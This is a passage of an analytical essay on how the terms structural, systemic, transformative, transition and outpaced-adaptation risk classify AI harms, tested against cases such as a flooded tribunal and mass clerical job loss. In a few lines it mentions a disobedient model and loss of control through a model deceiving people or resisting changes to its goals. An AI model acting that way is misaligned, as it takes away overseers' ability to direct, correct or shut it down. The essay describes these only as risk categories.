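Byrnes defended part of the old distinction because he wanted a word for cases in which an AI system does something its designers never wanted. Newcomers often assume that any AI catastrophe must be deliberate. But he agreed with Krueger that some catastrophes are neither accidents nor misuse. His example was a war in which AI systems on both sides follow their generals' orders and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems do roughly what their designers wanted, and neither side has to be a "bad actor".

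A comment under Clarke's post proposed borrowing a scale from law instead. Krueger's post included a slide on the same subject, adapted from one by Henry Ashton. The scale in the comment has five grades:

- Intent: a person wants the harm. This corresponds roughly to misuse.
- Oblique intent: the person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect.
- Recklessness: the person knows that it might follow.
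- Negligence: the person should have known that it might.
- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know.

This is an improvement when the dispute is about blame, because it leaves room for Krueger's careless developers, who are neither villains nor innocent victims of bad luck. Seb Farquhar similarly told Wentworth that negligent but unintended disasters lie between accident and misuse. Rob Bensinger worried that researchers who hear terms like "recklessness risk" may decide that they don't feel reckless at work and stop listening.

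The scale is less useful for naming fast change, because each grade describes what one person knew or wanted. Suppose the first company to sell an appeals agent has no reason to expect a flood. A year later, it has read about the German courts and knows what could happen. Its conduct has moved from accident to recklessness, but the tribunal receives the same appeals and has the same judges. In case D, an employer who replaces 200 clerks knows they will lose their jobs, and that knowledge is the same whether the country's other employers take four years or twenty to follow.

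### Kilian's three categories

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024, revised 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to turn the idea into a framework. Kilian defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events, incentives and inequalities of power. He starts from Clarke's two groupings and adds a third for feedback loops.

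"Antecedent structural causes" are features of society that make AI more dangerous. If companies are racing each other, one may release a misaligned model before testing it properly. Kilian also discusses software developers' custom of publishing their work for anyone to use, which has great benefits but can give a hostile group a powerful model whose safeguards it can remove. He also includes the gradual loss of human decision-making, since businesses and governments have incentives to hand over one process after another to AI.

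"Antecedent AI system causes" begin with the technology. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that choose what social media users see. He argues that they may gradually make users' preferences more extreme, which in turn changes politics. Another example is an AI system for discovering drugs, which researchers repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons in under six hours. By making such work easier, AI changes what a small group can do.

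"Deleterious feedback loops" occur when effects strengthen their own causes. Competition leads companies to deploy AI sooner and perhaps neglect safety. Governments invest more because they fear falling behind other states, and this investment intensifies the competition between companies. Kilian argues that American restrictions on advanced chips, motivated by distrust of China, encouraged China to develop its own chips faster.

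Kilian admits that sorting risks this way is a chicken-and-egg problem, because each kind of cause leads to the others. He also concedes that treating structure as a perspective, as Clarke did, may be clearer.

He says more about speed than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article does. He repeatedly refers to "rapid" integration of AI, and he worries that regulators and legislatures respond slowly compared with how fast AI develops. But his definition doesn't include speed, so a gradual erosion of human decision-making by custom and incentives could take a century and still count as a structural risk.

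The framework is also very broad. One of Kilian's examples of a risk caused by an AI system is a person who uses AI to design a biological weapon, which is plainly misuse. The cyberattack in case A would fit for the same reason, and case B would fit if competition had hurried the model's release. This breadth is reasonable in a guide to causes, and Kilian wants to show that structure lies behind most AI risks. But a term that includes an ordinary cyberattack would be of little use as a name for fast, society-wide change.

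### Feedback can make a structural risk fast

Kilian's category of feedback loops does help explain how structural harm might speed up. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) works through an example in detail. Pilditch imagines a government body whose analysts have to forecast world politics and advise on policy. Such forecasts are hard to make and check, so the analysts turn to language models for help.

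The trap develops in steps. Because few forecasts are clearly shown to be right or wrong, errors go unnoticed and the analysts come to trust the model. The organisation then saves money by doing less forecasting of its own, and its staff lose the skill needed to spot a bad forecast. Newer models write forecasts that are more convincing but may be no more accurate. Other organisations see this apparent success and adopt the same tool for fear of being left behind.

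Eventually, many institutions rely on the same adviser and make the same errors. Pilditch gives the example of two neighbouring countries whose models both recommend acquiring the same land. Both countries value it highly and neither will back down, so they drift into conflict. A bad decision in one area can also damage others, which makes the next forecast even harder.

Each step adds to the ones before it, so Pilditch expects the harms to grow faster than the number of users. He warns that the effects "can snowball rapidly". The speed of the loop matters because mistakes take time to discover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation takes three years to discover that its forecasts were wrong. If reliance on the tool doubles every two years, it will have grown almost threefold by then. If it doubles every six months, it will have grown 64-fold, and far more institutions will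 already have lost the people who could replace the tool.

Pilditch offers an argument about a hypothetical organisation, not a measurement. The loop might never start if users tested the forecasts against known outcomes, or if competing models gave different advice. He also points out that the same loops could spread good practice. Even so, his example is hard to reconcile with the view that structural risks always leave people plenty of time to respond.

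### Google DeepMind's two definitions

That view appears in the paper by Shah and colleagues, which gives two definitions of structural risk. Whether the term covers fast change depends on the definition.

The paper's summary defines structural risk as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. This could be called the single-change definition. It is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, and it contains nothing about time.

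A later chapter defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". This definition separates them from the other three areas, because misuse and misalignment involve intent, and mistakes involve only a short sequence of outputs.

The problem is the gap between a short sequence of outputs and plenty of time. The flood of appeals in case C builds up over a year. That is far too long to count as a mistake, since it involves hundreds of thousands of appeals and changes how people use the tribunal. But a year is not plenty of time for a tribunal that can add only enough judges to decide 20,000 more cases a year. The four-year version of case D falls into the same gap, because the economy's capacity to re-employ clerks would have to more than triple from the first year for no one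 to have to wait.

The time limit in the definition separates mistakes from structural risks only if old background conditions don't count as causes, because almost every harm has causes that go back a long way. When an AI agent overloads a power line, for example, the overload is partly due to how engineers built the grid decades earlier, yet Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake. The same problem arises if someone defends the definition by saying that it concerns the cause and not the harm, and that the tribunal had no spare capacity for years before the first AI-written appeal. The government could in principle have hired judges throughout that time, but the lack of capacity was also an old background condition.

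Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and that progress will then accelerate, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems. They cite Tom Davidson's estimate that AI might take only about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of human cognitive work to nearly all of it. This is a forecast of what AI could do, and employers might take much longer to use it. Still, it would be odd to assume that society could deal with structural harms at leisure during such a period.

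The researchers probably did not mean to make a claim about every structural risk. Most of their examples are slow, such as AI gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities, or everyone relying on the same assistant for moral decisions. Sudden mass unemployment isn't among them. The time condition fits those examples, but it leaves fast harms without a category.

Definitions also affect whether people think structural risk has begun. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) uses the same four areas and says that structural risks from agents are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. That is compatible with the surges in demand for public services that Schmitz, Hammond and Chan collected, because most of them did not depend on agents. Those surges still look like structural harm from AI under the single-change definition, but the fastest of them might not count under the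 plenty-of-time definition.

### Sorting the five cases

The table shows where the cases fall, with the fast and slow versions of case D on separate rows.

| Case | Single-change definition | Plenty-of-time definition | Kilian's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack | No: one person's behaviour | No: the user intends harm | Yes, as an AI-system cause |
| B: disobedient model | No: one system's alignment | No: the model acts knowingly | Yes, if competition hurried its release |
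| C: flooded tribunal | Yes | No: it fails within a year | Yes, as an AI-system cause |
| D: ten million jobs in four years | Yes | No: people cannot adapt in time | Yes, as an AI-system cause |
| D: ten million jobs in twenty years | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an AI-system cause |
| E: decisions handed to AI over thirty years | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a structural cause |

Case A is less clear-cut than it appears in its row, because the answer depends on whether the question is about one attack or AI-enabled cyberattacks in general. Stopping the attacker prevents that attack, so the harm is not structural by DeepMind's single-change definition. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns the level of risk, and if thousands of people could carry out similar attacks, stopping one of them would barely change that level. A crime investigator and a national defence planner could reasonably give different answers.

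The plenty-of-time definition has the oddest result. It includes the twenty-year version of case D, in which every clerk can find work without delay, but excludes the four-year version, in which the average clerk waits more than four years. In this sense, "structural risk" would mean nearly the opposite of the risk of fast change.

The single-change definition is the best of these candidates because it covers cases C and D and leaves out A and B. But it also covers both versions of case D and the thirty-year change in case E, so it doesn't distinguish fast change from slow change. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advanced AI will probably bring a period of unprecedented upheaval even if developers design it safely and people use it responsibly, and that unforeseen structural risks will come with that upheaval. This makes upheaval a source of structural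 risks but doesn't give the upheaval itself a name.

A structural analysis of case D would show that each employer saves money by replacing clerks and would lose business by holding back. That explains why no employer stops, but it is equally true whether the change takes four years or twenty. Explaining why only the faster change leaves clerks waiting for work also requires knowing how many people the economy can re-employ in a year, and none of these definitions calls for that figure.

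## Why does "systemic risk" mean different things in law and in science?

The European Union's law on AI and the International AI Safety Report both use the term "systemic risk", but they use it differently. In the report, it names one of three groups of risks. Both uses also differ from the older meaning in finance, the danger that trouble at one bank will bring down others. Whether the flooded tribunal or the lost clerical jobs count as systemic depends on which meaning is used.

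### Banks that fail together

Suppose bank A can't repay £10 million it borrowed from bank B, and B has only £8 million of its owners' money to absorb losses. B fails as well and can't repay bank C in full, although C may have lent carefully and never dealt with A. Economists call this contagion. Banks can also fail together without owing each other anything, for instance if they all hold the same kind of asset and its price collapses.

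After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board how to tell which institutions could endanger the rest. The resulting *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy (businesses and households outside finance).

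Because both conditions must hold, a bank failure that hurts nobody outside finance isn't systemic. Nor is a fall in house prices that makes millions of families poorer but leaves lending and payments working normally, however bad the recession that follows.

The guidance suggests judging an institution by its size, whether others could take over its services, and how closely it is linked to the rest of the system. That judgment can depend on conditions at the time, because in a panic even a minor failure may make people doubt all other banks. The underlying problem is incentives, as it was for structural risk. Each bank weighs the dangers to itself and has little reason to consider what its failure would do to others.

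The regulation that governs the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's watchdog for financial stability, defines "systemic risk" in a very similar way. EU law therefore now has two definitions of the term, one for finance and one for AI.

Members of the board's scientific committee have applied the financial definition to AI. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) worry that traders who rely on similar models might all sell at once, and that many firms might depend on the same few AI providers. They rank speed fifth among eleven features of AI that could make a crisis worse. They mean the speed of transactions and automated reactions, which can be too fast for attempts to stop a market panic. This speed is measured in seconds or hours, not the years a displaced clerk needs to adjust.

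Cecchetti and colleagues also think that current regulation, including the EU's AI Act, may not go far enough in addressing systemic risk. They mean risk to the stability of the financial system. The Act does have rules for models "with systemic risk", but those rules mostly address other risks.

### Harm from widespread use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (AI that can do many different tasks) by how the harm arises. In malicious use, someone sets out to cause harm. In a malfunction, the AI system fails or behaves in unexpected, harmful ways. Systemic risks result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy".

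This edition puts two risks under that heading: the effect on the labour market and the risk to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", which is accepting a system's output without enough scrutiny. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people.

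In the legal sense, a harm can be systemic because so many people use the technology, even if it doesn't spread from one institution to another. For example, a million people could each lose the habit of checking what a chatbot tells them, without any of them affecting the rest. A banker might reasonably doubt that this harm is systemic, since it isn't clear which system has failed.

The list is short partly because this edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous one also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, so the scientists may still consider a risk systemic even if it isn't on the 2026 list. They also warn that their three categories don't cover everything and may overlap. In Case E, for example, institutions hand decisions to AI until people can't take them back. The cause is widespread deployment, but the result looks a lot like "loss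 of control", which Bengio and colleagues put under malfunctions.

The definition doesn't mention pace, so automation that takes forty years is as much a systemic risk as automation that takes four. The scientists do worry about speed, but mainly as a problem for policymakers. Capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a useless measure, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government faces much the same choice when it must decide whether to hire judges before it knows how many appeals are coming.

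A footnote to their definition warns that the EU uses the term differently.

### The EU's definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

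*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) points out that this meaning differs from the financial one, in which an entire system might collapse through interconnected failures. Recital 110, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose, partly keeps the financial meaning when it mentions the danger that one event might set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity.

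The Act also uses the phrase to classify products. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and developers of such models have extra duties. A product can therefore count as a "model with systemic risk" before anyone has identified a particular harm it might do.

The definition is too abstract for an engineer to apply, so the EU had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code explains what counts as a systemic risk.

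It begins by repeating the Act's list of five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It gives many examples of these, such as major accidents, discrimination, and harm to privacy, mental health, the environment or democratic processes. Two of the examples, risks to economic security and risks from the concentration of power, matter a good deal for fast, society-wide change.

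The appendix then gives three essential characteristics, all taken from the Act. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six further characteristics contribute to making a risk systemic:

- Capability-dependent: the risk grows as models become more capable, or appears only at the frontier.
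- Reach-dependent: it grows as the model reaches more people.
- High velocity: it can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations".
- Compounding or cascading: it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: repairing the damage would take extraordinary effort, money or time, if it could be done at all.
- Asymmetric impact: a few people or events can do damage out of proportion to their number.

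"High velocity" is the part of these official definitions closest to the idea of an adaptation backlog, because it compares the speed of a harm with the speed of the response. But it is only a contributing characteristic, so speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be systemic. The term also doesn't specify whose response is too slow. The response to a computer attack might be a software patch that takes a week, while the tribunal would need more judges, who take years to recruit. "Asymmetric impact" describes a lone attacker well but the tribunal poorly, because hundreds of thousands of people file its appeals.

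Appendix 1 ends with four "specified" systemic risks. A company that signs the code must always assess these, but it decides which of the wider examples count as systemic for its model.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
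- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: large populations or important decision-makers become targets of persuasion or deception that distorts what they believe or do.

These four risks are mostly forms of misuse or misalignment. CBRN attacks, cyberattacks and manipulation usually require someone who intends harm, although the CBRN entry also covers accidents and a model might manipulate people without being told to. Loss of control may arise from misalignment, deception or a model resisting changes to its goals, among other causes. None of the four covers cases where people use well-behaved models lawfully, but the combined effect is more than an institution can handle.

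The EU lists weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as its four systemic risks, but Bengio and colleagues put all four in their two groups of risks that are not systemic. Their main systemic risk, disruption of the labour market, is not among the EU's four and would have to be covered under "economic security" or "society as a whole".

### The dispute over the narrow list

The March 2025 draft split required and optional risks more sharply. It made only the four risks compulsory and moved discrimination to the optional list, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal not optional*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that Recital 110 itself names discrimination and harm to privacy.

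The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected too, in a public letter that month to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They wrote that they had never meant to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the Act works in two steps. The EU first decides which models to cover, based on either their capabilities or their reach. The developer of a covered model must then assess any danger it poses to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The negotiators accused the drafters of confusing the two steps by using the test for choosing models to narrow the list of risks. They added that only legislators may make such a basic change.

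The Act's wording doesn't settle the matter. The negotiators can point to the five protected interests and the long list in Recital 110, but Article 3(65) says that the *risk* must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which is hard to read as a rule about models alone.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, blames the Act's drafting, which he criticises for vague and overlapping terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" in a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. He finds that the definition can be read in two ways, leaving it unclear where a risk has to come from and how much of the EU market it has to affect. He fears that developers will exploit this. A company could accept that a risk is serious but argue that it is not "systemic", or that it fits none of the code's categories.

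One reason for the drafters' approach was their commitment, in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), to measures that are suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome, and to taking account of international approaches to AI risk. Another was their assumption that few companies would have to comply. When the Commission published the final code, they put the number at 5 to 15, because they regarded a link to frontier capabilities as the core of the legal definition. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the $10^{25}$ threshold within a few years, so they wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

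Another argument for the short list was that it would be easy to comply with, since many AI companies already had safety frameworks covering similar risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Civil society groups replied, in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), that only one of the frameworks the drafters had cited made a meaningful attempt to deal with human rights and child sexual abuse content. A law that only copies companies' existing practices can't correct their omissions.

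A better argument for the narrow list is that extra duties for the developers of the largest models wouldn't prevent a harm that a small, cheap model could also cause. A developer also can't count a tribunal's pending appeals by testing its model. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face used a similar observation against the drafters. It argued that assessing a model without its context would handle some systemic risks badly, and that the draft's categories would draw effort away from risks with better evidence.

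The final code partly addressed the critics' concerns. Companies that sign it must draw on the wider examples, including economic security and concentration of power, when they list possible risks. They should also consider how fast people are adopting AI, which makes sense if the harm depends on mass use. But the list of risks they must always assess still has four entries.

The EU's code and the scientists' international report use the term differently because they serve different purposes, even though Yoshua Bengio chaired both the report and the group that drafted the code's technical safeguards. The report sorts harms by mechanism to help policymakers understand them, and it does not recommend any particular policy. The code has to explain what the law requires of companies, using a definition that its drafters had no power to change.

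### A taxonomy on the broad reading

Uuk and colleagues adopted the EU definition before the code existed and arrived at a much longer list. They searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents for closer checking, and they kept 86. They identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it in those documents.

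The categories include control, security and warfare, which largely overlap with the code's specified risks. But they also include the economy, democracy, power, the environment, governance, "irreversible change" to society, and harm to non-humans, including AI that can suffer.

One reason the list is so broad is that Uuk and colleagues set out to study "large-scale societal risks", a phrase that leaves out the Act's condition about frontier capabilities. They searched for "structural risk", "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk". The results are a useful overview of the large harms that academics discuss, but they can't show what academics mean by "systemic", because many of the documents may never use the word. Uuk and colleagues described their reading of the documents as "rapid", planned a more thorough one for a later version, and did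 not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

The paper summarises an earlier list of systemic risks, by Aguirre, that includes disruption of work and rising unemployment "at rates faster than society can reasonably adjust", which is very nearly a definition of fast, society-wide change. The paper's own taxonomy, however, lists disruption of work under "economy" without mentioning its rate. It includes speed only among its 50 sources of risk, as AI development that outpaces regulation and as AI operations too fast for people to correct. The paper concludes that systemic risks are usually cumulative, and often more like climate change than a sudden event, which is the opposite of what a banker who lived through the 2008 financial crisis would expect.

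### The cyberattack and the tribunal change places

The table applies the three official meanings to the five test cases. For the EU it uses the drafters' narrow reading.

| Case | Finance | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack | Only if it disrupts financial services badly enough to hurt the wider economy | No: malicious use | Yes, if the attack is large and sophisticated |
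| B: disobedient model | Only on the same condition | No: malfunction | Yes, if people can't reliably direct or stop the model |
| C: flooded tribunal | No | Yes | Probably not: it doesn't take a frontier model to write an appeal |
| D: ten million jobs in four years | Only if unpaid debts damage the banks | Yes: labour market | Possibly, as a risk to economic security, and high velocity helps |
| D: ten million jobs in twenty years | Very unlikely | Yes: labour market | Possibly, but without high velocity |
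| E: decisions handed to AI over thirty years | No | Yes, though it overlaps with loss of control | Possibly, as a risk to society that is hard to reverse |

The EU and the scientists classify cases A and C in opposite ways. A large cyberattack is a systemic risk for the EU, but the scientists classify it as malicious use. The flood of appeals is systemic for the scientists because it comes from many people using AI, but it lacks the code's first essential characteristic. An official in Brussels and a contributor to the international report could therefore agree that AI poses "systemic risks" while thinking of different events.

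The result for case C depends on who is right about the Act. If the negotiators are right, a developer whose model is already covered must assess risks to fundamental rights, which include claimants' right to a hearing within a reasonable time. But each developer could still argue, with some justification, that its model caused only a small part of the flood.

Under the financial definition, the loss of ten million jobs in case D isn't a systemic event in itself, for the same reason that a fall in house prices isn't. But in the four-year version, 6.8 million clerks are eventually waiting for work at the same time, and many of them will have mortgages. If enough of them stop paying, banks may make losses and cut their lending to everyone else, which would be systemic. In the twenty-year version, each clerk finds new work at once, so this chain of defaults has no obvious way to start. The financial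 definition doesn't mention speed, but speed matters here because it determines how many clerks are out of work at the same time.

The EU's narrow reading also means that a harm that depends on mass use could drop out of the legal definition at about the time it becomes large. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, and that standard rises every few months. A capability usually starts at the frontier, where it is expensive and few people use it. By the time 200,000 extra tribunal claimants can afford to use it, it may be several generations behind, and the risk would no longer be specific to the frontier.

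## What do "transformative", "transition" and "disruption" add?

"Structural" and "systemic" describe where a harm comes from or how it spreads. Other writers name the change itself, calling AI transformative or warning of a transition or a disruption. Most of these words describe how large the change is, but not how fast it happens.

### As large as the industrial revolution

The term "transformative AI" came out of Open Philanthropy's attempt to decide what to fund. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written when the grantmaker was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky judged that these two revolutions had mattered most in history.

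Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
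- It is itself the main driver, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky wanted a term that didn't depend on how closely AI resembles a human mind. A system that was brilliant at science but bad at everything else could count as transformative. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He mentions speed only in passing, saying that AI might change the economy "possibly quickly".

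According to a later note by Open Philanthropy, most people who encountered the definition mistakenly took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually describes a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, the note charts six measures of human power and well-being, on which the industrial revolution stands out far more than the Black Death or the world wars. A footnote adds that most of AI's impact need not arrive in the next few decades. Developments in that time might instead make the later impact nearly inevitable, as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been by 1810. AI could therefore be transformative in this sense even if society had a century to adjust.

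### Three levels of transformation

By 2019 the word had spread, and consultants and governments were using it for almost any effect of AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four existing definitions, found them all somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI could permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
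- Transformative AI could do the same to most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI could also cause a sharp break in the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

All three levels require "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Getting rid of electricity now, for instance, would probably kill a great many people. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Karnofsky's definition matches only the third level, so when two people agree that AI will be "transformative", one may be thinking of a change like electricity and the other of a change like the invention of farming.

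Irreversibility is a poor guide to the harm that speed does. In case D, the backlog eventually clears, and the job losses are irreversible but the same at either pace.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat speed as a question for future research. They think AI could reach the scale of electricity much sooner than electricity did, because it can use the extensive information technology already in place. That speed might cause new problems for policymakers even if the eventual change were no larger. After earlier waves of automation, entrepreneurs found new uses for the labour that machines had freed, but a rapid wave might not give them time to do so. They add that radical change could come without smaller changes beforehand to serve as a warning.

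### What would "transformative risk" mean?

"Transformative risk" could mean any risk from transformative AI. That would include a powerful model turning on its developers and a terrorist using one to design a weapon, which are risks that already have names.

It could instead mean the risk that AI transforms society, but a transformation may be good. The industrial revolution eventually made people far healthier and richer, and many people who work on AI hope for something similar. Only added words saying that the transformation is harmful or too fast would identify the risk.

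LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms, warns that people may be able to apply terms based on social impact only after AI has spread through the economy. A government that waited for proof of transformation before hiring judges or funding retraining would be too late. The review also notes that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intended. Many readers misunderstood Open Philanthropy's definition of "transformative AI", so a law that used the term could easily have this problem.

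### Transition risk and the coal plant

"Transition risk" has an established meaning in climate finance. In a 2015 speech, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, described three ways climate change could threaten financial stability. Physical risks come from events such as floods and storms that damage property. Liability risks arise if people who suffer losses seek compensation from those they hold responsible. Transition risks are the financial losses that could result from adjusting to a low-carbon economy. In 2017, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an industry group that advised companies on what to tell investors, reduced these to two categories, physical and transition.

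Suppose a coal power station can run for another 20 years and earns its owner £50 million a year. If the government announces that all coal plants must close in 20 years, the owner loses nothing. If the deadline is five years instead, the owner loses 15 years of earnings, or £750 million, and a bank that lent against those earnings may lose money too.

Carney therefore said that the speed at which investors revalued such assets could be decisive for financial stability, and that an early start and a predictable path would keep the risk down. The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board expressed the same worry in the title of a 2016 report, *Too late, too sudden*.

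Two parts of this carry over well to AI. The first is that it separates the process of change from the outcome. A person can want a low-carbon economy and still worry about transition risk. Similarly, a person can look forward to a world with very capable AI and still dread the four-year version of case D. The word "transition" leaves room for both attitudes in a way that "transformative risk" doesn't.

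The other is the idea that people make long-lived investments which a sudden change can strand. A 55-year-old clerk has spent decades learning her job and may be counting on ten more years of it. She can retire before her job goes if clerical work disappears over twenty years, much as the coal plant can wear out before it has to close, but probably not if it disappears over four. Central banks already compare "orderly" and "disorderly" paths to a low-carbon economy, and a labour ministry could do something similar for AI.

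The comparison misleads in other ways too, most seriously because the low-carbon transition is a remedy. Society accepts the losses it causes to avoid worse physical damage, so delay adds damage that climate scientists can try to estimate. Slowing AI down would postpone its benefits, but employers don't replace clerks with AI to prevent a greater harm. Someone who borrows the term "transition" may also adopt the assumption that the change has to happen.

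"Transition" also implies an end state. For the energy transition, many governments have committed to net-zero emissions, but none has agreed on what an economy full of AI should look like, or whether AI will stop improving long enough for people to adjust to that economy.

Finally, "transition risk" was made for investors and banks. Climate policy has a separate phrase for the interests of workers, "just transition", which appears in the preamble to the Paris Agreement. A financial regulator who hears "AI transition risk" might reasonably think of loans to companies that AI will put out of business. That risk is real, but it doesn't include harms such as a claimant waiting two years for a benefits decision.

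### Disruptions from outpaced societal adaptation

The closest match to fast, society-wide change is "Disruptions from Outpaced Societal Adaptation", the last of nine risks listed in *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a report from a Berlin think tank. It is the danger that people adopt AI so quickly and at such a scale that this "might outpace the ability of society to adapt effectively". The report groups the nine risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks.

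The backlog model centres on that comparison. The category can apply without a malicious actor or a faulty system, and it distinguishes the two versions of case D, which neither the single-change definition of "structural" nor the scientists' definition of "systemic" could do.

Maham and Küspert give examples from work, education and relationships. They write that even economists who are optimistic about AI and jobs warn that retraining and social protection may come too late, which could widen wage inequality. Schools and universities quickly banned ChatGPT for fear of plagiarism, while the European University Association argued that they should adapt to it. People formed attachments to AI companions, and some were heartbroken when an update changed how the companion behaved.

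The example of AI companions shows that the category is broader than its title. A lonely person can become dependent on a chatbot even if everyone else adopts it slowly, and it isn't clear that any amount of notice would have prevented the heartbreak. Speed matters more in the school example, because teachers given two years to redesign their assignments would have had less reason to ban anything.

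A looser reading would widen the category further, because someone can say after almost any disaster that society failed to adapt in time, even after a cyberattack on a hospital that hadn't updated its software. One could keep the phrase useful by applying it only to changes that would have done much less harm if they had arrived more slowly. The flood of appeals counts if the government would have used the extra time to hire judges. A single cyberattack doesn't count, but the general spread of hacking tools might, because defenders need time to repair their systems, so the boundary with misuse is not perfectly sharp.

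PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI threats, reuses the phrase in its entry *Disruptions from Outpaced Societal Adaptation*. It files the entry under "Human-Computer Interaction" and then under loss of human agency and autonomy, where few people would look for job losses. The entry lists no countermeasures because the database links countermeasures to risks through attack methods, and this risk has none linked to it.

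"Disruption" alone would be a worse name. In business, largely because of Clayton Christensen's work on "disruptive innovation" in the 1990s, it suggests a newcomer overtaking complacent rivals, and entrepreneurs boast of it. In everyday speech, a disruption is an interruption that ends, such as a cancelled train, but American towns that lost their factories to Chinese imports were still suffering long after the surge in imports had levelled off. Most of the longer phrase's meaning comes from "outpaced".

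### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument about pace, that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

They start from the growth of AI's "cognitive labour", roughly how much thinking AI systems can do. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, puts this growth at more than twentyfold a year. For now it has a limited effect on science, because AI can't replace researchers. Once AI can, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate than the rate at which universities train scientists.

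Suppose AI does a thousandth as much research as all human scientists (an invented figure). If its contribution grows twentyfold a year, it matches theirs in a little over two years and is twenty times theirs a year later. Twenty times the effort won't produce twenty times the discoveries, since researchers tend to make the easier ones first and experiments take time. But a century of progress in a decade requires only a tenfold speedup, and the effort could keep growing.

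MacAskill and Moorhouse think that very rapid progress would follow even if AI never improved itself in a feedback loop, companies stopped adding computing power, and algorithms improved more slowly. This depends on AI being able to meaningfully replace human researchers. If AI can design a thousand drugs but people still have to run the clinical trials, the trials will limit how fast medicine advances.

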